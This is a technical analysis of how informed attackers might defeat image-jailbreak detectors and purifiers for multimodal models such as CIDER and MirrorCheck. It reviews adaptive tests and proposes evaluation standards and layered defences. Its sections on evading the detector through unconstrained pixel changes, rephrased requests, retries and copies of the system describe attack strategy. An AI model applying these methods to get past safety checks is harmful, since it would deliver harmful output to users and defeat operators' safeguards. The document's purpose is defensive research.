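Attackers who know how DiffPure works can alter a picture so that the purified version still fools the classifier. CIDER relies on the same kind of denoiser, so an informed attacker might defeat it too. There seems to be no published test of this. Xu and colleagues tested CIDER only on images that attackers had optimised without regard to the detector. The best available answer comes from comparing what an attacker has to do to defeat DiffPure and CIDER, and from adaptive tests of other multimodal defences.

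### Two conditions instead of one

An attack on DiffPure succeeds if the classifier mislabels the purified picture. An attack on CIDER has to meet two conditions with the same picture:

1. The model gives a harmful answer when it receives the original picture.
2. cos(t, e₀) − cos(t, eₖ) ≤ τ at all seven checkpoints.

Both conditions are less strict than they look. CIDER passes any picture it doesn't flag to the model unchanged, so the jailbreak doesn't have to survive denoising, whereas an attack on DiffPure does. The second condition lets the embedding move a long way under denoising, provided its similarity to the text doesn't fall by more than τ. It amounts to seven inequalities on a picture with 338,688 colour values, at the size CIDER's encoder uses. An attacker therefore has many values to adjust and few constraints to meet, though this doesn't prove that a suitable picture exists.

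Xu and colleagues' results suggest that an image can jailbreak a model without carrying harmful meaning that denoising removes, so the same image can also get past the detector. In their main test, 9% of the pairs got past CIDER and drew a harmful answer from MiniGPT-4, although nobody had optimised the images to keep the similarity drop small. No pair did both on LLaVA-1.5, though a blank picture probably would.

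Both models often comply with harmful requests even when the picture has little effect. To make a model comply when it reliably refuses such requests with ordinary pictures, a picture would need a much stronger effect, and researchers haven't shown whether it can have one while keeping the drop small.

Xu and colleagues believe that one threshold works for several models because similar attacks leave similar noise patterns. If so, the threshold is fitted to the patterns of current attacks, and an attacker who looks for a different pattern may evade detection.

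### How much freedom the attacker has

Tests on classifiers usually limit the change to each colour value, because the attacked picture must still match its correct label. A jailbreak attacker supplies the picture and has no original to preserve, so need not keep to that limit. In classifier tests, smooth changes made without this limit defeated DiffPure almost completely.

Extra freedom to change pixels doesn't help an attacker who ignores the detector. In Weng and colleagues' benchmark, images with no limit on pixel changes both evaded CIDER and jailbroke the model less often than images with a limit of 64/255, perhaps because denoising changed their bolder patterns more. An attacker who knows about the detector could use the same freedom to find an image that jailbreaks the model and passes CIDER.

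A jailbreak attacker also writes the request, and Zhu and colleagues' threat model for CoDefend lets the attacker change the image and the text together. This matters more for CIDER than for a purifier, because CIDER's score depends on the wording. An attacker can change the similarity drop by rephrasing the request without altering the image, an option that someone attacking an image classifier doesn't have.

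A jailbreak attacker also needs only one success, because one good jailbreak image can work for many requests. Robust accuracy is an average over hundreds of images, each attacked separately, so a detector could catch almost every image in a benchmark and still miss the one that people share.

Retries help the attacker further. Suppose an image gets past the detector 30% of the time and the model then complies 20% of the time. Each submission has a 6% chance of success, but ten independent submissions have a 46% chance of at least one success. If the detector always gives the same result for the same image, the attacker has to change a flagged image before resubmitting it.

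### What a service can keep secret

The most damaging attacks on DiffPure needed working copies of the purifier and the classifier, both of which a company can withhold. DiffPure was much more robust against attackers who lacked those copies, so keeping them secret can add a lot of protection.

Almost nothing about the published version of CIDER is secret. Xu and colleagues released the code, the LLaVA encoders are public, and the paper gives the number of denoising iterations and the rule for setting τ. To keep some details secret, a company could replace the denoiser and encoders and set the threshold using its own users' traffic. It would then have to repeat the tests, because the published detection rates apply only to the original combination.

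A detector can also reveal its decisions through its replies. CIDER refuses with fixed wording, so a user can tell whether the detector or the model refused a request. Using the same wording for both kinds of refusal would give an attacker less information, though differences in response time might still reveal which one refused.

The protected model may be harder for an attacker to get past than the detector. In the survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed, one attack that used generated pictures succeeded in 94% of attempts against MiniGPT-4, but only 46% against GPT-4o and 20% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were structured images, and the two closed models are now old, but the comparison still shows how much of a service's protection can come from the model itself.

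### Steering an answer and paying for the computation

An attack on a classifier has to move an image across a decision boundary, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a useful harmful answer that may run to several paragraphs. This difference affects only the first condition. CIDER's alarm is a binary label, so evading it resembles an ordinary attack on a classifier in that respect.

The difference matters more for MirrorCheck, which generates a new image from the model's caption. Because a caption is made of separate words, a tiny change to a pixel either changes a word or has no effect on the caption. The attacker therefore can't compute an exact gradient from the generated image back to the original and has to approximate it.

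Computing time is unlikely to deter a determined attacker. In Kassis and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, computing gradients through the purifier took about three times as long as purification alone. CIDER's whole check takes about one second. If the same ratio applied, a thousand attack steps with ten random purifications each would take roughly eight hours on one graphics card, ignoring differences in hardware, plus the time to compute the model's own gradients. That is a long time to spend on one answer, but not on an image that works on many requests. It is also short enough for a detector's developers to run this attack as a test before they publish.

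### MirrorCheck against attackers who know it

Fares and colleagues ran two adaptive tests of MirrorCheck. Both used attacks designed to produce a wrong caption, so neither test shows how the detector would handle a jailbreak.

In the main test, the attacker knew the captioning model, the image generators, all ten encoders and the detection method. The attacker had to make the model produce a chosen caption while keeping the attacked picture similar to its redrawn version, and could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The random version of MirrorCheck classified over 98% of images correctly when it used at least seven encoders. With one encoder and the strongest random changes to its weights, accuracy was 71%.

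These results offer limited reassurance because the test used only ten attacked images. Even if the detector caught all ten, its true miss rate could be substantial. A detector that misses 26% of attacked images would still catch all ten in about 5% of such tests.

The attack also seems to have been weak. The same version of MirrorCheck, with seven or ten encoders, classified 91 to 92% of images correctly in the transfer attack on the same model when the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker who knows the detector can always use that simpler attack, so the extra knowledge shouldn't make detection easier. With so few images, the difference could be due to chance, but poor gradients could also explain it. Fares and colleagues approximated the broken gradient with a small network trained on features from 34,000 clean pictures, and it may have been inaccurate on attacked ones.

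The second test gave the attacker a different objective and varied how many of the detector's encoders the attacker knew. The table shows the percentage of images that MirrorCheck classified correctly.

| Encoders in the detector | Attacker knows all | One hidden | Two hidden | Attacker knows all, weights randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 90 | – | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| 3 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 75 |
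| 4 | 65 | 65 | 85 | 75 |
| 5 | 75 | 75 | 85 | 85 |

Assuming that half the images were attacked, MirrorCheck did no better than guessing when it used a single encoder that the attacker knew. When it used several encoders and the attacker knew them all, its accuracy was 75%, which is not high for a detector, although Fares and colleagues say that it is. If MirrorCheck still flagged 13% of clean photos, as it did in the non-adaptive test, it caught about 63% of the adaptive attacks, down from 87%.

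Keeping the only encoder secret raised accuracy from 55% to 90%, but hiding one of three or four encoders made no difference. Every figure in the table is a multiple of five percentage points, which is consistent with a test on only 20 images, so differences of five or ten points mean little.

With three encoders, accuracy approached 95% in the main test at the lower noise levels, but was 75% in the second test when the attacker knew every encoder and the detector randomised their weights. The set-ups differed in several ways, but the gap is a reason not to treat one adaptive attack as the worst case.

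Attacks adapted to evade MirrorCheck had less effect on the model's captions. Fares and colleagues measured how closely the captions matched the attacker's chosen ones, and the average similarity was 0.73 for the ordinary attack and 0.60 to 0.67 for the adaptive ones. Fu and colleagues attacked MiniGPT-4 with the same method and found a similarity of 0.73 with attacked pictures and 0.42 with clean ones. If UniDiffuser has a similar baseline, the adaptive attacks kept more than half of the ordinary attack's effect on the caption. The drop supports the argument that an attacker can't fully evade the detector and fully achieve the attack's goal at once, at least when that goal is to change the caption.

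### Purifiers against informed attackers

Fu and colleagues' test of the purifier DiffCAP against an informed attacker is also hard to rely on. The attacker computed gradients as if DiffCAP returned the image unchanged, a shortcut that had made DiffPure look much more robust than it was.

The attacker also averaged over only three random runs, and this averaging made the attack stronger on three of the four question sets. On VQAv2, for instance, OpenFlamingo's accuracy with DiffCAP was 47.1% on clean pictures, 44.5% under the attack without averaging and 39.5% with it. Averaging over more runs might well lower accuracy further.

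Alotaibi and Ahmed's June 2026 survey lists four diffusion-based defences for text and multimodal models. Kang and colleagues had attacked DiffPure by computing gradients through it, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published attack that does this for any of the four. Of these, only CoDefend handles images, and the list omits DiffCAP. *PureProof*, a CVPR 2026 paper, reports targeted attacks on multimodal models that survive diffusion purification.

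An attack that survives purification might also escape CIDER, because denoising that leaves the adversarial pattern in place shouldn't greatly reduce the image's similarity to the text. CIDER could still detect such an attack, though, because denoising can shift the image's embedding away from the text without disabling the attack.

CIDER would therefore probably fail against an attacker who has copies of the detector and the protected model, especially if the model is easy to jailbreak. The outcome is much less certain if the attacker lacks those copies. The adaptive tests so far are too small or too weak to show that any of these defences would withstand adaptive attacks.

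### What a credible evaluation would report

A useful test would include at least three attackers: one who ignores the detector, one who can only submit inputs and read the replies, and one with a full copy of the system. The informed attackers should do at least as well as the uninformed one. If they don't, researchers should look for faulty gradients before concluding the defence is robust. They should also check that adding attack steps and random runs no longer changes the result, as Li and colleagues did for DiffPure.

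The test needs many separately optimised images rather than four images paired with hundreds of requests. A detector would have to catch about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of an attacker's images get through. The attacker should also be able to reword requests and resubmit images. The researchers should report the share of requests that get a harmful answer within one, ten and a hundred tries.

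False alarms need equally thorough testing, with the threshold fixed beforehand. The harmless inputs should pair ordinary questions with images people really upload, such as receipts, screenshots, medical scans, collages and compressed photos. Showing that the false positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such inputs with no alarms. If a detector raises more false alarms on X-rays than on holiday photos, evaluators should report both rates, since an average would hide the problem from a hospital considering the detector.

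Researchers should also run every attack with and without the detector and count its blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

### Using a detector as one layer

CIDER's published results best support the modest use of catching recycled attack images. Many people who try a jailbreak will copy an image that someone else optimised against an undefended model, and CIDER has caught those images most often. The results give less support for using it against someone with the skill to attack the detector itself.

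Different defences can work against different attacks. Weng and colleagues found that AdaShield-A, which adds a protective prompt, worked best against structured images, while CIDER worked best against most kinds of optimised images. Fu and colleagues recommend using a varied set of defences and testing them regularly, because any single defence may fail against a new attack.

Combining layers helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if the same attacks fool both. An informed attacker looks for attacks that fool both, so a service should measure the combined miss rate directly.

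A service can also make a detector more useful by counting alarms per account instead of refusing a request after each alarm. The table assumes that every account uploads ten pictures, that one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and that alarms are independent. The detector catches 80% of attacks.

| Alarms needed for a review | Honest accounts reviewed, 5% false positives | Honest accounts reviewed, 30% false positives | Attackers reviewed | Share of reviewed accounts that are attackers, 5% false positives |
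|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 85% | Over 99.9% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 62% | Over 99.9% | 8% |
| 4 | 0.10% | 35% | 99.9% | 49% |

At a 5% false positive rate, requiring four alarms before a review makes about half of the reviews worthwhile. At 30%, which is closer to CIDER's results on everyday questions, the service would still review a third of its honest users. False alarms also come in clusters in practice. A radiologist who uploads scans all day might trigger a review every morning, so a person should look at the account before the service suspends it.

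This approach works against people who experiment on the live service, because every failed attempt adds to the count. It does not stop an attacker who perfects an image on a private copy of the system and submits it once, or who spreads attempts over many accounts. When a single harmful answer could do serious damage, the service has to rely on the model's own refusals and on checks of the answer before the user sees it.
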